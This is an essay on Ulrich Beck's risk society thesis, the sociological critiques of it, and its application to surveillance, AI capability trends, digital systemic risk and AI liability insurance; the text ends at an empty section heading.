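# Ulrich Beck's risk society thesis and its use in AI risk governance

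## What Beck argued in Risk Society, and why Chernobyl seemed to confirm it

In a risk society, the central conflicts are about the production and distribution of dangers created by modernization, and no longer only about the distribution of wealth. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015), then a professor at Bamberg, introduced the idea in his 1986 book *Risikogesellschaft*. He was thinking mainly of nuclear power, chemical pollution and contaminated food. Scholars, mainly in Europe, have since applied his concepts to artificial intelligence and its regulation.

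Beck's book appeared on 25 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. He had written the manuscript before the accident. He finished the preface in April, and in May he hurriedly added a preamble that took the disaster as confirmation of his argument. Veit Braun and Vicky Kluzik recount this history in *Beck to the Future*, a fortieth-anniversary essay in Soziopolis, and count 25 editions and translations into 35 languages. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, the sociologists who introduced the English translation, *Risk Society* (1992), put sales at some 60,000 copies in the first five years, a figure few post-war works of social science had reached. According to Soziopolis, most German sociology programmes no longer teach the book.

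Beck presented *Risk Society* as "projective social theory" rather than a set of research findings, and admitted that it came "without any methodological safeguards". He wrote that "we do not yet live in a risk society", though he thought West Germany had begun the transition by the early 1970s at the latest. His claims are about the direction in which society is changing, which makes them suggestive but rather hard to test.

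### From distributing goods to distributing dangers

Beck argued that as long as most people lack food, housing and income, politics centers on who gets how much, and people put up with smoke and dirty rivers to escape poverty. He thought this no longer held in the rich welfare states, where productivity and social protection had left few people in material need. The same growth in productive power had also released hazards on a scale nobody had known before. Unlike goods, which people want more of, contamination is something they can only prevent, deny or pass on to someone else.

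Beck anticipated the objection that risk is as old as humanity. Columbus took risks, but they were personal. Medieval Paris was filthy because it lacked sanitation, and anyone could smell the filth. The newer hazards come from industrial overproduction, and they spread. Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry but were losing trees to other countries' emissions. A nuclear accident can injure people born years later and far away.

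Beck emphasized that people cannot taste DDT in tea or formaldehyde in a cake. Workers who lose their jobs know it directly, but tea drinkers depend on other people's instruments to detect the residue, theories to connect it with a factory or farm, and thresholds to judge whether it matters. The scientists, lawyers and journalists who do this measuring and defining therefore gain political power.

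Scientific experts also lose authority because they often don't answer the question people asked. In 1985, West Germany's council of environmental experts stated that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. In its next sentence, the council conceded that children living near industrial emitters sometimes showed dangerous concentrations. Lash and Wynne describe a British case in which farm workers reported illness from herbicides. A government committee made up largely of toxicologists consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. When pressed, the committee specified that this held if the herbicides were made and used correctly. The farm workers were the experts on how herbicides were used in practice. They knew that label instructions went missing, that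 protective clothing was often inadequate and that people sprayed in the wrong weather.

If science and law cannot settle such disputes, politics also takes place outside parliaments and governments. Beck uses the word subpolitics for decisions made there that reshape society. Firms and laboratories practise it whenever they choose which technology to develop, in the name of progress and without a vote, and so do the people who resist them. By the mid-1980s, parents of children with pseudo-croup, an illness that brings violent coughing fits, had formed more than 100 citizens' groups across West Germany. They gathered data and pointed out that children fell ill unusually often at short-term levels of 200 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air, half the German limit. They also showed that official readings stayed within the limit because the authorities averaged badly polluted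 districts with wooded suburbs.

### Modernization against itself

Beck called the whole process reflexive modernization. Modernization dissolved feudal society in the nineteenth century and, as it continues, is now dissolving industrial society without a revolution. Industrial society leaves the stage, Beck wrote, "via the back stairs of side effects". The word "reflexive" misleads many readers because it sounds like reflection. *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, a 2009 article by Beck, distinguishes an initial, unreflected self-confrontation, in which institutions run into the consequences of their own success, from the awareness that conflict over those consequences may then awaken. German agriculture, for example, was undermining its own basis whether or not anyone had thought about it. Between 1951 and 1983 the use of artificial fertiliser rose from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare.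 Grain yields doubled and potato yields rose by a fifth, but spending on chemicals rose far more, while the soil lost fertility and wild species disappeared.

The farmer harmed by this is also an example of the boomerang effect, in which those who produce or profit from a danger eventually suffer from it. The harm can be financial. Land loses value near a planned power station, and Beck called such losses "ecological expropriation" because the owner keeps the title but loses the worth. The effect also crosses borders. Rich countries shipped pesticides and hazardous factories to poor ones, and the residues came back in fruit, cocoa beans and tea. Beck summed up this reach in the book's most famous line, "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". In the same chapter, he observes that wealth collects at the top and risks at the bottom, and he dwells on Bhopal, the Indian city where a gas leak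 from a chemical factory killed thousands in 1984. Sociologists have disputed the line ever since, sometimes overlooking this attention to inequality. By 2009 Beck was describing climate change as both hierarchical and democratic.

Responsibility for such damage is hard to assign because each party can blame another. Farmers over-fertilise, but European rules push them towards mass production. Chemical companies sell the fertiliser, authorities license it, and scientists advise the authorities. In 1986 Beck called this a "general lack of responsibility"; two years later, in *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes"), he named it organised irresponsibility. As he explained in 2009, institutions have responsibility in the sense of a remit, yet they enjoy impunity because the harm they produce jointly falls within no single institution's area of competence.

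Legal rules help to keep things that way. Beck uses the term "relations of definition" for the rules that settle who must prove harm, what counts as proof, who is responsible and who pays. In a London lecture, *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) compared them with Marx's relations of production, arguing that control over the rules of proof gives power in a risk society much as ownership of factories does in a capitalist one. His best example, from the 1986 book, is the contrast between German and Japanese rules of proof in pollution cases. German law required victims to trace an individual injury to an individual polluter, which is impossible where many chimneys feed the same air and the illness has several possible causes. Japanese judges accepted a statistical correlation between pollution levels and certain diseases, and they ordered companies to pay large damages.

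Beck concluded from this that a demanding standard of proof protects researchers from publishing errors but, when applied to pollution, reduces the number of risks the law recognises without reducing the pollution. That seems right, though he doesn't discuss the opposite mistake, in which a court makes a firm pay for an illness the firm did not cause.

The other half of the book concerns private life. Beck argued that modernization was also dissolving the class cultures, the nuclear family and the lifelong job on which industrial society had rested. Women entered paid work, divorce became common, and employers made hours and workplaces flexible, which left some people in insecure underemployment. People were freed from inherited roles and had to put together their own biographies, much as the Reformation had freed people from the Church. He called this individualization. Like the argument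 about hazards, it describes industrial society undermining its own foundations as it develops. Beck connected the two in the 2006 lecture, where he argued that when experts cannot agree on whether genetically modified food is safe, the decision is left to the "responsible consumer", who is in the worst position to make it.

### Why the new dangers defeat calculation

Insurance is the standard way modern societies handle accidents. An insurer estimates the probability *p* of a loss and its size *L*, then charges each customer somewhat more than *p* × *L*. With enough customers, the premiums cover the claims. In a conversation recorded in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), Beck called insurance the key answer to the uncertainties of modernization. People in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had assumed that a worker hurt in a factory must have made a mistake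 and was therefore to blame. Insurance removed this moral dispute and made the injury a shared cost.

The method needs an accident with limits in space and time, a basis for estimating its frequency, and damage that money can compensate. Beck argued in 2006 that global risks meet none of these conditions. They are de-localized. Climate change crosses borders, nuclear waste outlasts any planning period, and the chains of effect in a financial crisis are too long for anyone to assign causes reliably. They are incalculable, because people may not know what they do not know. His example was the refrigerant gases called CFCs. The chemists Rowland and Molina did not hypothesize that CFCs destroy the ozone layer until 1974, about forty-five years after the gases were discovered. Before then nobody could have estimated the probability of the damage, because nobody suspected it. Global risks are also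 non-compensable. If the climate has changed irreversibly, a payment afterwards comes too late, so Beck, following the French theorist François Ewald, argued that precaution through prevention replaces compensation.

Part of this was already in the 1986 book. Beck complained that reactor safety studies estimated only the accidents that engineers could quantify. Opponents of nuclear power considered any probability too high if a single accident meant annihilation. In the formula, when *L* has no upper limit or no price, a small *p* does not guarantee a small product.

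Beck found a practical sign of the breakdown in the insurance market. Nuclear plants, he wrote, are "not privately insured or insurable". He later turned this remark into a test, by which a hazard that private insurers refuse to cover is no longer a calculable risk. The test is attractive because it relies on companies whose business is pricing risk, rather than on engineers or protesters. If a reactor were as safe as its builders promise, someone should be willing to insure it. But an insurer may also refuse to cover a loss whose probability it knows because the sum is too large for its capital, so a refusal is evidence that a risk is incalculable but does not prove it.

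### Chernobyl, concept by concept

In February 1987 Beck examined the Chernobyl accident in detail in *Die Entmündigung der Sinne* ("The disempowerment of the senses"), an article for a trade union journal. He argued that nobody in West Germany would have noticed anything if the weather services had failed, the mass media had kept quiet and the experts had not quarrelled. The lettuce was as green and crisp as ever, but its owners could not sell it, and it hardly mattered for sales whether the lettuce was contaminated or only counted as contaminated. Beck distinguished the hazard itself, the account of it that institutions construct, and what ordinary people believe at fourth hand. He held that the three vary independently, which would explain why panic and indifference followed each other so closely.

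The accident also exposed the difference between safety and probable safety. Beck said that reactor experts can promise only probable safety, and that their calculations would remain true even if three or four more plants blew up. The second claim is too strong, because although one accident cannot refute a low probability, several in quick succession would make it very hard to believe. But he was right that the public had heard "safe" where the experts could only have meant "unlikely to fail".

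The radioactive cloud drifted over the most heavily armed border in the world. Some West Germans blamed a "communist reactor". Beck thought this got the lesson backwards, because national governments could still decide about technology at home but could no longer guarantee that their citizens' health was safe from decisions made elsewhere. Ministries told individuals to make up for the "residual risk" by taking personal responsibility, an example of what he would soon call organised irresponsibility. The response also illustrated relations of definition, since officials could harmonise or raise the permitted limits and so make contamination count as normal. Makers of Geiger counters, powdered milk and frozen vegetables profited from the disaster.

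Beck noticed that trade unions and employers, who had jointly sustained West Germany's consensus on technology since the war, were spectators in the revived dispute over nuclear energy, while protesters faced the state directly. His proposal was also subpolitical. He argued that engineers and scientists should have a protected right, comparable to the right to strike, to criticise technology inside their own firms and professions, because in many fields only insiders know enough to recognise the dangers.

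The best evidence on how people lived with the fallout comes from fieldwork that Lash and Wynne describe in their introduction to Beck's book. It was done among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive caesium from Chernobyl had fallen on the hills. The contamination lasted far longer than scientists had predicted, and many farmers came to suspect the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. They hesitated to say so because their children, brothers and friends worked there. Experts had lost credibility, as Beck would expect, but the farmers did not openly revolt.

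Chernobyl matched Beck's description of a danger that people cannot perceive, that crosses borders and that embarrasses its experts. Risk Society had already discussed the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the match was not a lucky guess. The accident gave less support to his claim of a shared fate. By Soziopolis' figures, about 50 people died directly of radiation poisoning and several thousand from later effects, and the neighbouring city of Pripyat had to be abandoned, but Beck himself noted that there had so far been no dead or injured in Central Europe. A single accident also could not show that a whole society had become a different type of society.

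### Manufactured risk and world risk society

Readers often credit Beck with the term "manufactured risk", but it belongs to the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who developed similar ideas largely independently. Giddens contrasted external risk, which comes from nature, with manufactured risk, which human decisions produce, especially in science and technology. Beck's own term was "manufactured uncertainties". The confusion can be traced to the 2010 conversation that Culver and colleagues published. In it, the historian Lawrence Culver reports that Beck used "manufactured risk" for risk amplified by, for example, a self-interested security state. On the next page, Beck is quoted using "manufactured uncertainties" with a different meaning: risks that arise as answers to the uncertainties of modernity, with even the best science constantly producing new ones.

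Beck coined the phrase "world risk society." In *Risk Society*, it means little more than that pollutants circulate globally. In the 2006 lecture, he used it to make a sharper point, that "risk means the anticipation of catastrophe." Once a terrorist attack has happened, it is a catastrophe, and the risk is now the next attack, or the loss of civil liberties that people fear in response. Beck concluded that it makes no difference whether the world is objectively safer than it used to be, because people who expect disaster feel compelled to act.

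This moves the thesis well away from the contaminated soil of 1986. Risks now exist through images, forecasts and mass media, and they include terrorism, where harm is intended rather than a side effect. Beck used the 2003 Iraq War to illustrate the difficulty this creates for governments. States fought the war at least partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from reaching terrorists, though nobody could know whether that would happen. Doing nothing would also have meant deciding without knowing. Beck expected politicians to overreact, because they face worse consequences for failing to prevent a disaster than for overreacting.

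## What sociologists dispute: class, calculation, history and attribution

### Class

In a 2026 essay for the Austrian magazine Wespennest, Emanuel Deutschmann, a sociologist at Flensburg, disputes Beck's line that smog is democratic. He cites the Chernobyl "liquidators", the soldiers, building workers, engineers, doctors and radiation monitors who enclosed the wrecked reactor and were the people most exposed. The Soviet state had conscripted some of them, and many developed cancer and died early. Deutschmann adds that damage to health decreased with distance from the reactor, and that environmental sociologists keep finding dirtier air where poorer households and migrant minorities live. His sources include work by Tobias Rüttenauer and colleagues on England and Germany.

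The air pollution evidence is stronger than the Chernobyl evidence. The liquidators included doctors and engineers, so their deaths show inequality based on occupation and state orders more than on class. Distance from the reactor is also a rough guide to exposure, since rain largely determined where the caesium fell, and it affected hill farmers in Cumbria, more than 2,000 kilometres away.

Beck knew that risks accumulate among the poor, but he expected the largest hazards to reach the rich as well. Much of his politics depends on this expectation. Klaus Rasborg, who translated the book into Danish, explains in *Ulrich Beck* (2021) that Beck gave no class the leading role Marx gave the workers, because the destructive side of modernization affects everyone.

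Earlier critics had mostly replied that class persists in spite of the new risks. Dean Curran, a Canadian sociologist, argued in *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013) that the growth of risk makes class more important, and that Beck's own theory can explain why. He thought Beck was wrong to treat risk as all-or-nothing catastrophe, against which wealth is useless. Most risks come in degrees, and where they do, people with money can buy a house upwind or live off savings during a crisis, while people without it are left more exposed. If a rich family can halve its exposure to pollution and a poor one cannot, a rise in pollution from 10 units to 40 widens the gap between them from 5 units to 20, even though neither family's wealth has changed. Curran calls the resulting positions "risk-class". A 2017 LSE review of his 2016 book describes how he extended the argument to climate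 change and the financial crisis.

Beck replied in the same journal that Curran had considered only individual life chances. He argued that systemic risks involve interactions among states, firms, science, law and the media, and so cannot be reduced to individual exposure. He now called class "too soft a category" for the explosive inequalities of world risk society, whereas he had earlier argued that risk levels people. Curran's rejoinder, *What is a critical theory of the risk society?* (2013), took up the distinction between individual and systemic risks and returned to the distribution of wealth and power. Beck had a point, because a banking collapse is more than the sum of household losses. But households have very different means of coping with a collapse, and Beck's reply does not rebut that part of Curran's argument. In *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* (2018), Curran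 observed that Beck had greatly influenced the study of class, but not mainly because people accepted his claims about it.

Sociologists also dispute individualization, the other half of Beck's book. Beck argued that an "elevator effect" in postwar West Germany had raised everyone's income, education and leisure while leaving the gaps between people much the same, and that people had stopped living and thinking as members of a class. He later called class a "zombie category", a dead concept that sociologists still used. The British sociologist Will Atkinson objected in 2007 that Beck was ambiguous about what class was and contradicted himself about whether it had died. Atkinson's later article *Class, Individualisation and Perceived (Dis)advantages* argues that people can attribute their own fate to their own choices and still see the social world in class terms. He accepted that this might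 be called "both/and", a favourite formula of Beck's, but thought it neither new nor damaging to class analysis.

Beck replied in 2007 that individualization is something institutions do when they attach wages, rights and benefits to individuals, so interviews about how people see themselves cannot refute it. He also argued that class analysis compares people within one country, while some of the steepest inequalities are between countries. Atkinson responded with *Beyond False Oppositions* (2007).

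The second point seems right to a degree, but it supports studying class across borders as much as it supports dropping the concept. The first is less convincing, because Beck had also claimed that class cultures were dissolving, and interviews are relevant to that claim. *Introduction to the GBCS and Elites*, which opens a journal issue on the Great British Class Survey, is blunter and calls it "downright embarrassing" to go on describing class as a zombie after years of austerity. But Beck never denied that inequality was large, so its becoming more visible doesn't count against him the way Atkinson's evidence does.

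### Calculation

Deutschmann's larger disagreement with Beck is about incalculability. For his 2025 book *Die Exponentialgesellschaft* ("The exponential society"), he collected data on more than 80 trends in the economy, ecology, the pandemic, technology, mobility and population, and found that all of them were exponential. Because there were no exceptions, the sample was probably not random. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period, so anyone who knows its present size *N* and its doubling time *T* can estimate its size after a time *t* as *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*).

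Deutschmann argues that climate change frightens people because they know fairly exactly what is coming, and that Beck's incalculable risks are often just "uncalculated". People could calculate them but prefer not to, or companies look only as far as the next quarter and politicians only as far as the next election. Deutschmann also thinks Beck was unfair to the scientists who set pollution limits, whom the 1986 book mocks as magicians with a third eye. He admits that some limits are arbitrary. For example, in April 2021 the German government first proposed closing schools at 200 weekly coronavirus cases per 100,000 people, then settled on 165 through political bargaining.

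One of his examples shows that calculating a risk requires an estimate of how common the hazard is. A public dashboard put the chance of meeting at least one infectious person at 3 percent in a group of 2, 27 percent in a group of 20 and 95 percent in a group of 200. These figures roughly match the formula 1 − 0.985^*n* for a group of *n* people, which assumes that about 1.5 percent of the population is infectious. Epidemiologists can estimate that share because infections are common and leave traces in wastewater, but reactor meltdowns are rare and nobody has a comparable count for them.

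His main illustration of predictable growth is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he says the engineer Gordon Moore inferred from four data points in the 1960s. The example is weaker than it looks, because Moore expected a doubling every year in 1965 and corrected this to every two years in 1975. Over a decade, the first rate gives a 1,024-fold increase and the second a 32-fold one, so the forecast could be out by a factor of 32 even though the growth was exponential.

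Deutschmann counts the capabilities of AI among his trends, and these have been measured unusually well. The research organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

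The growth rate has been less constant than Deutschmann's argument requires. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time at about seven months and the leading model's time horizon at about an hour. At that rate, the horizon would be around seven hours in November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, though on a new and harder set of tasks.

If the present rate holds for another year, the time horizon would be about 270 hours, but that figure wouldn't directly measure danger. Estimating the probability and size of a loss would also require knowing who will use the models and for what, which safeguards will fail, and how far the damage will spread. It is even uncertain how well the horizon predicts useful work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored by computer, and models do worse on messier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows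 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Deutschmann is right about the pace of AI progress, and a government surprised by it has mostly failed to project the trend. But the harm from AI is still incalculable in Beck's sense. Deutschmann concedes that some risks remain incalculable, especially in geopolitics, and one of his examples is the Russian drone that damaged the steel shell over the Chernobyl reactor in February 2025. He also concedes that wide uncertainty returns wherever an exponential trend breaks.

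Beck's test for whether a risk is incalculable, that private insurers refuse to cover it, has also been disputed. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism* (2004), the sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle examined the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorism was one of Beck's examples of an uninsurable risk, yet American insurers had been covering it, usually without charging separately for it, and they paid out tens of billions of dollars. Many then excluded it from new policies, until Congress agreed in late 2002 that the government would share the largest losses. Ericson and Doyle concluded that insurers often take on risks they cannot calculate, relying on judgement, exclusions and state support. Nuclear power is another example, since pools of insurers have sold reactor operators limited cover since the 1950s.

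Beck could reply that the coverage limits prove his point, because the public bears any losses above them. That supports his claim that private insurance cannot bear the worst cases, but it doesn't save insurability as a test. Insurers evidently cover some things they cannot calculate, and their willingness to do so depends a good deal on how much capital they have and what the state has promised.

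### History

Beck contrasted the new dangers with those of the nineteenth century, which he thought were confined to particular places and occupations. The French historians Jean-Baptiste Fressoz and Fabien Locher doubt that earlier societies were unaware of wider environmental dangers. Their article *Modernity's Frail Climate* (2012) traces a long argument over whether people were harming the climate by cutting down forests. In 1821, after years of cold weather and floods, the French interior ministry asked its prefects whether the climate of their districts had changed and whether deforestation was to blame.

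Fressoz's book *L'Apocalypse joyeuse* (2012) finds similar disputes over vaccination, gas lighting, steam boilers and chemical works. Neighbours of early factories complained about the fumes, and doctors sided with them or with the manufacturers. An 1810 decree required dangerous and foul-smelling factories to obtain a licence and gave neighbours a hearing. Neighbours of a licensed factory could sue for compensation but had little chance of closing it. Fressoz concludes that people saw the dangers of industry and argued about them, and that experts and officials then found ways to make those dangers acceptable.

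This is awkward for any account in which industrial society believed in progress until about 1970 and only then recognized its dangers. Beck's best reply is that the earlier hazards were smaller. The theory that forests governed the climate of France was partly wrong, and no chemical works of 1810 could contaminate a continent or thin the ozone layer. He could also say that reflexive modernization does not depend on when people became aware of the dangers. But then the change of epoch has to rest on the hazards alone, and Beck also rested it on a new kind of public conflict over them. His narrower concepts fit the history fairly well. The 1810 decree changed who had to prove what and who could be made to pay, which makes it a good example of relations of definition from some 170 years before Beck's work on risk.

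The anxiety of the 1970s and 1980s has another possible explanation. In *Risk and Security*, Kaufmann and Wichum (2016) recall a paradox that the German sociologist Franz-Xaver Kaufmann had described by 1973: people demand more security as their lives become more secure. If he was right, a rise in public worry is poor evidence that danger has risen.

### Attribution

Niklas Luhmann, the other prominent German sociologist of risk in Beck's time, thought the opposite of risk was danger ("threat" in Kaufmann and Wichum's translation), not safety, as experts usually assume. Possible harm is a risk to those who attribute it to their own decision, and a danger to those who attribute it to something outside themselves, including other people's decisions. A company that chooses CFCs as a refrigerant runs a risk, while the same gases are a danger to a shepherd in Patagonia who lives under a thinner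 ozone layer. A lower estimate of the skin cancer rate may not reconcile the shepherd with the company, because the shepherd also objects to someone else having made the choice. With CFCs, people made this attribution decades after the decision.

Luhmann concluded that nobody can choose safety, because giving up a technology is also a decision and may leave people worse off. He also argued that additional safety systems make a plant more complex and can create new faults. When damage builds up from thousands of decisions, he added, a person harmed by it cannot say which company was responsible.

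This last point is close to Beck's organised irresponsibility, but Luhmann and Beck disagreed about the cause. Luhmann traced the problem to the way modern society divides into law, politics, science and the economy, each with its own logic and none in charge. He thought that stricter rules or better ethics would not solve it, and that people who expected politics to solve it were asking too much of politics. He later suggested temporary agreements between those who make decisions and those affected by them. Beck thought that particular legal rules produced the impunity and that different rules could end it. The Japanese pollution rulings support Beck's view, since they made companies pay without any change in how society as a whole was organised.

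Marxist critics complained that Beck let those responsible for risks escape blame. In GegenStandpunkt's *RISIKO!*, a scornful review from the 1980s, the reviewer quotes his remark that everyone is "cause and effect and thus non-cause" and accuses him of replacing the purposes of firms and governments with a vague "system". Beck was criticizing how institutions avoid blame, though out of context the remark does read like an excuse for them.

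To explain why people fear some dangers and disregard others, the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that communities select the dangers that let them blame whoever breaks their norms. On their account, egalitarian groups fear environmental disaster because it counts against big business, while people attached to free markets or established authority play down the same hazards. Later surveys found that these worldviews correlate with particular fears but account for only a modest part of the differences between people, and critics have called the theory circular. The theory would help explain why a movement suspicious of large companies and a strong state chose to oppose nuclear power, but it can't establish whether the movement was right about reactors.

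Beck wanted to treat risks as both real and socially defined. In *Risk Society* (1986) he wrote that the greater a danger is, the more likely people are to deny it, which makes sense only if the danger exists whatever they believe. He also wrote there that the link between an injury and industry is open to an almost endless number of interpretations. In *World Risk Society* (1999) he called the choice between realism and constructivism a pragmatic one. So far the two claims are compatible, since a ministry can decide how much caesium makes a lettuce unfit for sale without affecting the rate at which caesium decays.

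Beck's two accounts of risk become inconsistent when he uses them to argue for a new epoch. In 1986 he based the argument on hazards being larger and less calculable than before, a claim about the physical world that could be false. By 2006 he based it on the expectation of catastrophe, whether or not the world was objectively safer. If expectation is enough, it is hard to see why France was not already a risk society in 1821, when people there worried about the country's forests and weather.

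## How the thesis has been applied to digital technology and AI

### Beck on digital freedom

Beck died on 1 January 2015, before today's AI systems existed, and his writing on digital technology is mainly about surveillance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting communications around the world. One of its programmes, Prism, drew on the data of American internet companies. Beck called the threat from this surveillance a "digital freedom risk" and added it to his list of global risks, alongside climate change, nuclear energy, finance and terrorism.

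Beck (2014) said in *Digital Risk In The Modern Society* that the digital catastrophe would be perfect global surveillance, which had not happened yet and which people might not recognise until it was too late. He explained why in *The Digital Freedom Risk*. The violation of freedom "does not hurt", and nobody falls ill or loses a house to a flood. No accident like Chernobyl had started the debate, and the public learned of the danger only because one insider revealed the secret. Beck therefore thought public awareness of this risk was more fragile than awareness of any other. He also expected fear of terrorism to outweigh concern about it.

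The contrast with nuclear power is smaller than it sounds, because nobody could see or taste the fallout either. But West Germans could buy a Geiger counter to detect it, while people have no instrument for detecting that an agency has copied their emails. The loss of freedom can still be observed in part. Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Snowden's disclosures, presumably because readers feared that someone was watching.

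Beck's claim that all these risks are "collateral effects of a successful modernization" is harder to defend, because the NSA meant to collect the data, whereas pollution is a side effect. In the 2014 interview, Beck himself said the agency had decided to take the whole haystack instead of searching it for a needle. He added that the individuals responsible did not feel accountable. This is a complaint about abuse of power, which older ideas about constitutional rights explain at least as well as the risk society thesis does.

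Beck saw few defenders of digital freedom. He compared asking the state to protect it to asking the fox to look after the chickens, and young users did not seem to fear control. Courts and data protection officers had powers only within their own territories, so he thought they would "fail, even if they work". This was a bit too pessimistic, since in October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, largely because of NSA surveillance, though the surveillance went on. Beck also disliked the advice to encrypt one's messages, because it makes individuals responsible for a global problem. He wanted data protection to be a global human right, and he asked whether the law should require large digital companies to have a whistleblowers' union and a professional duty of resistance. This idea resembles his 1987 proposal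 to protect engineers who criticise their employers' technology, and it suits a danger that only insiders can see.

People feel the injury more easily once officials act on the data. For about six years, the Dutch tax authority used self-learning algorithms to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. It wrongly penalised thousands of families, many of whom fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The parents knew they had been harmed, but they couldn't see why the authority had picked them.

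### Innovation before decision

Dean Curran, who had already revised Beck's account of class, produced the fullest early application of Beck's thesis to the digital economy. In *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy* (2017), he argued that digital companies create *faits accomplis* outside democratic control.

This develops Beck's idea of subpolitics, and the order of events matters. A company releases a product without asking anyone's permission. People then organise their friendships and work around it, and the older alternatives disappear. By the time a parliament debates the product, its members can discuss how to live with it but can hardly decide whether to have it, even if nobody planned this.

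Curran gave three examples: the effect of digital communication on personal contact and solitude, the threat that AI will increase unemployment and inequality, and the environmental harm from devices that are always on and frequently upgraded. The environmental example fits Beck's thesis best, since the waste and energy use are unwanted side effects. The loss of solitude is harder to call a hazard, because many people like being reachable and no authority could set a permitted limit for it, as regulators do for sulphur dioxide.

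Unemployment and inequality caused by AI fit Beck's thesis poorly because they belong to the conflict over wealth. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, society would in that respect look more like the industrial society that Beck thought was ending.

Parliaments can sometimes undo an accomplished fact. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the major social media platforms. The ban took effect 19 years after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and that delay supports Curran's argument even if the ban itself doesn't.

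Curran's later work is about systemic risk, in which one failure endangers a whole system. *Connecting risk* (Curran, 2020) begins with the 2008 financial crisis, when the failure of one industry threatened the entire economy, and extends the analysis to digital networks. Curran's University of Calgary profile also lists a 2025 article with Elizabeth Cameron on the inversion of Metcalfe's law. The law holds that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its number of users, because the number of possible pairs does too. Ten users can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950. The inversion concerns the systemic risk that this growth brings, since a connection that carries data can also carry a fault.

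In a popular article republished by Stuff, Curran compared the digital economy with banking before 2008. Banks had borrowed so heavily that they had little money left to absorb losses. Digital companies are similarly eliminating the non-digital alternatives people could fall back on, while connecting more and more datasets and platforms. One of his warning signs is the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which led to thousands of cancelled flights, and he expects AI to make such weaknesses worse. Here he relies not on Beck but on the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that highly interconnected systems without enough backup are prone to catastrophic failure. Perrow's theory has the practical advantage of identifying something to fix. A regulator can require an airline to keep a backup system, but it is much less clear what a regulator should do about Beck's incalculable risks.

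### Insurers and AI liability

Beck's insurance test can be applied to AI, because since 2025 American insurers have had to decide whether to cover it. The trade reports on their decisions do not discuss Beck, so the comparison is an inference.

Many US businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or, for example, libel a competitor. Insurers take much of their standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. In October 2025 PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that the office had filed new exclusions in many states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), one of the new forms, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The law firm Fenwick describes a broader exclusion that also removes cover for bodily injury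 and property damage. The definition of generative AI, as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code.

Insurers took up the option of excluding AI from their policies. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) noted growing interest in these exclusions. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No "admitted" product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer under the regulator's rules) was available to replace the lost cover. By November, the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your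 clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

But some insurers do cover AI explicitly. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling policies, through the start-up Armilla, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found a divided market in September, in which most insurers' policies did not mention AI, leaving claims open to dispute. Fenwick compares this with cyber risk, which older policies neither included nor excluded. Insurers then excluded it, and later sold separate cover for it. A partner at the law firm Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the discussion was moving from whether AI risks exist to how to underwrite them.

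Beck's test therefore gives no clear answer for AI. Exclusions are weak evidence that a risk is incalculable, because insurers exclude risks for many reasons, including the wish to charge separately for them. The filing also added exclusions for human trafficking and for assault, which nobody thinks is incalculable.

Some AI losses may also be uninsurable because they could all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and one fault would hit them all. The insurer still averages 100 claims a year, but it gets 10,000 in about one year out of a hundred and none in the others. It therefore needs $10 billion available instead of about $130 million, even though the probability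 and size of each firm's loss are known and have not changed.

The CrowdStrike failure was a mild example. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent. Insurers survived partly because their policies left most of the loss with customers. The exclusions and the new policies have little to do with the catastrophes that worry AI researchers most, for which no payment could compensate. Beck's original argument about non-compensable harm applies to those catastrophes without relying on the insurance market.

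### Who answers for the Hugging Face break-in

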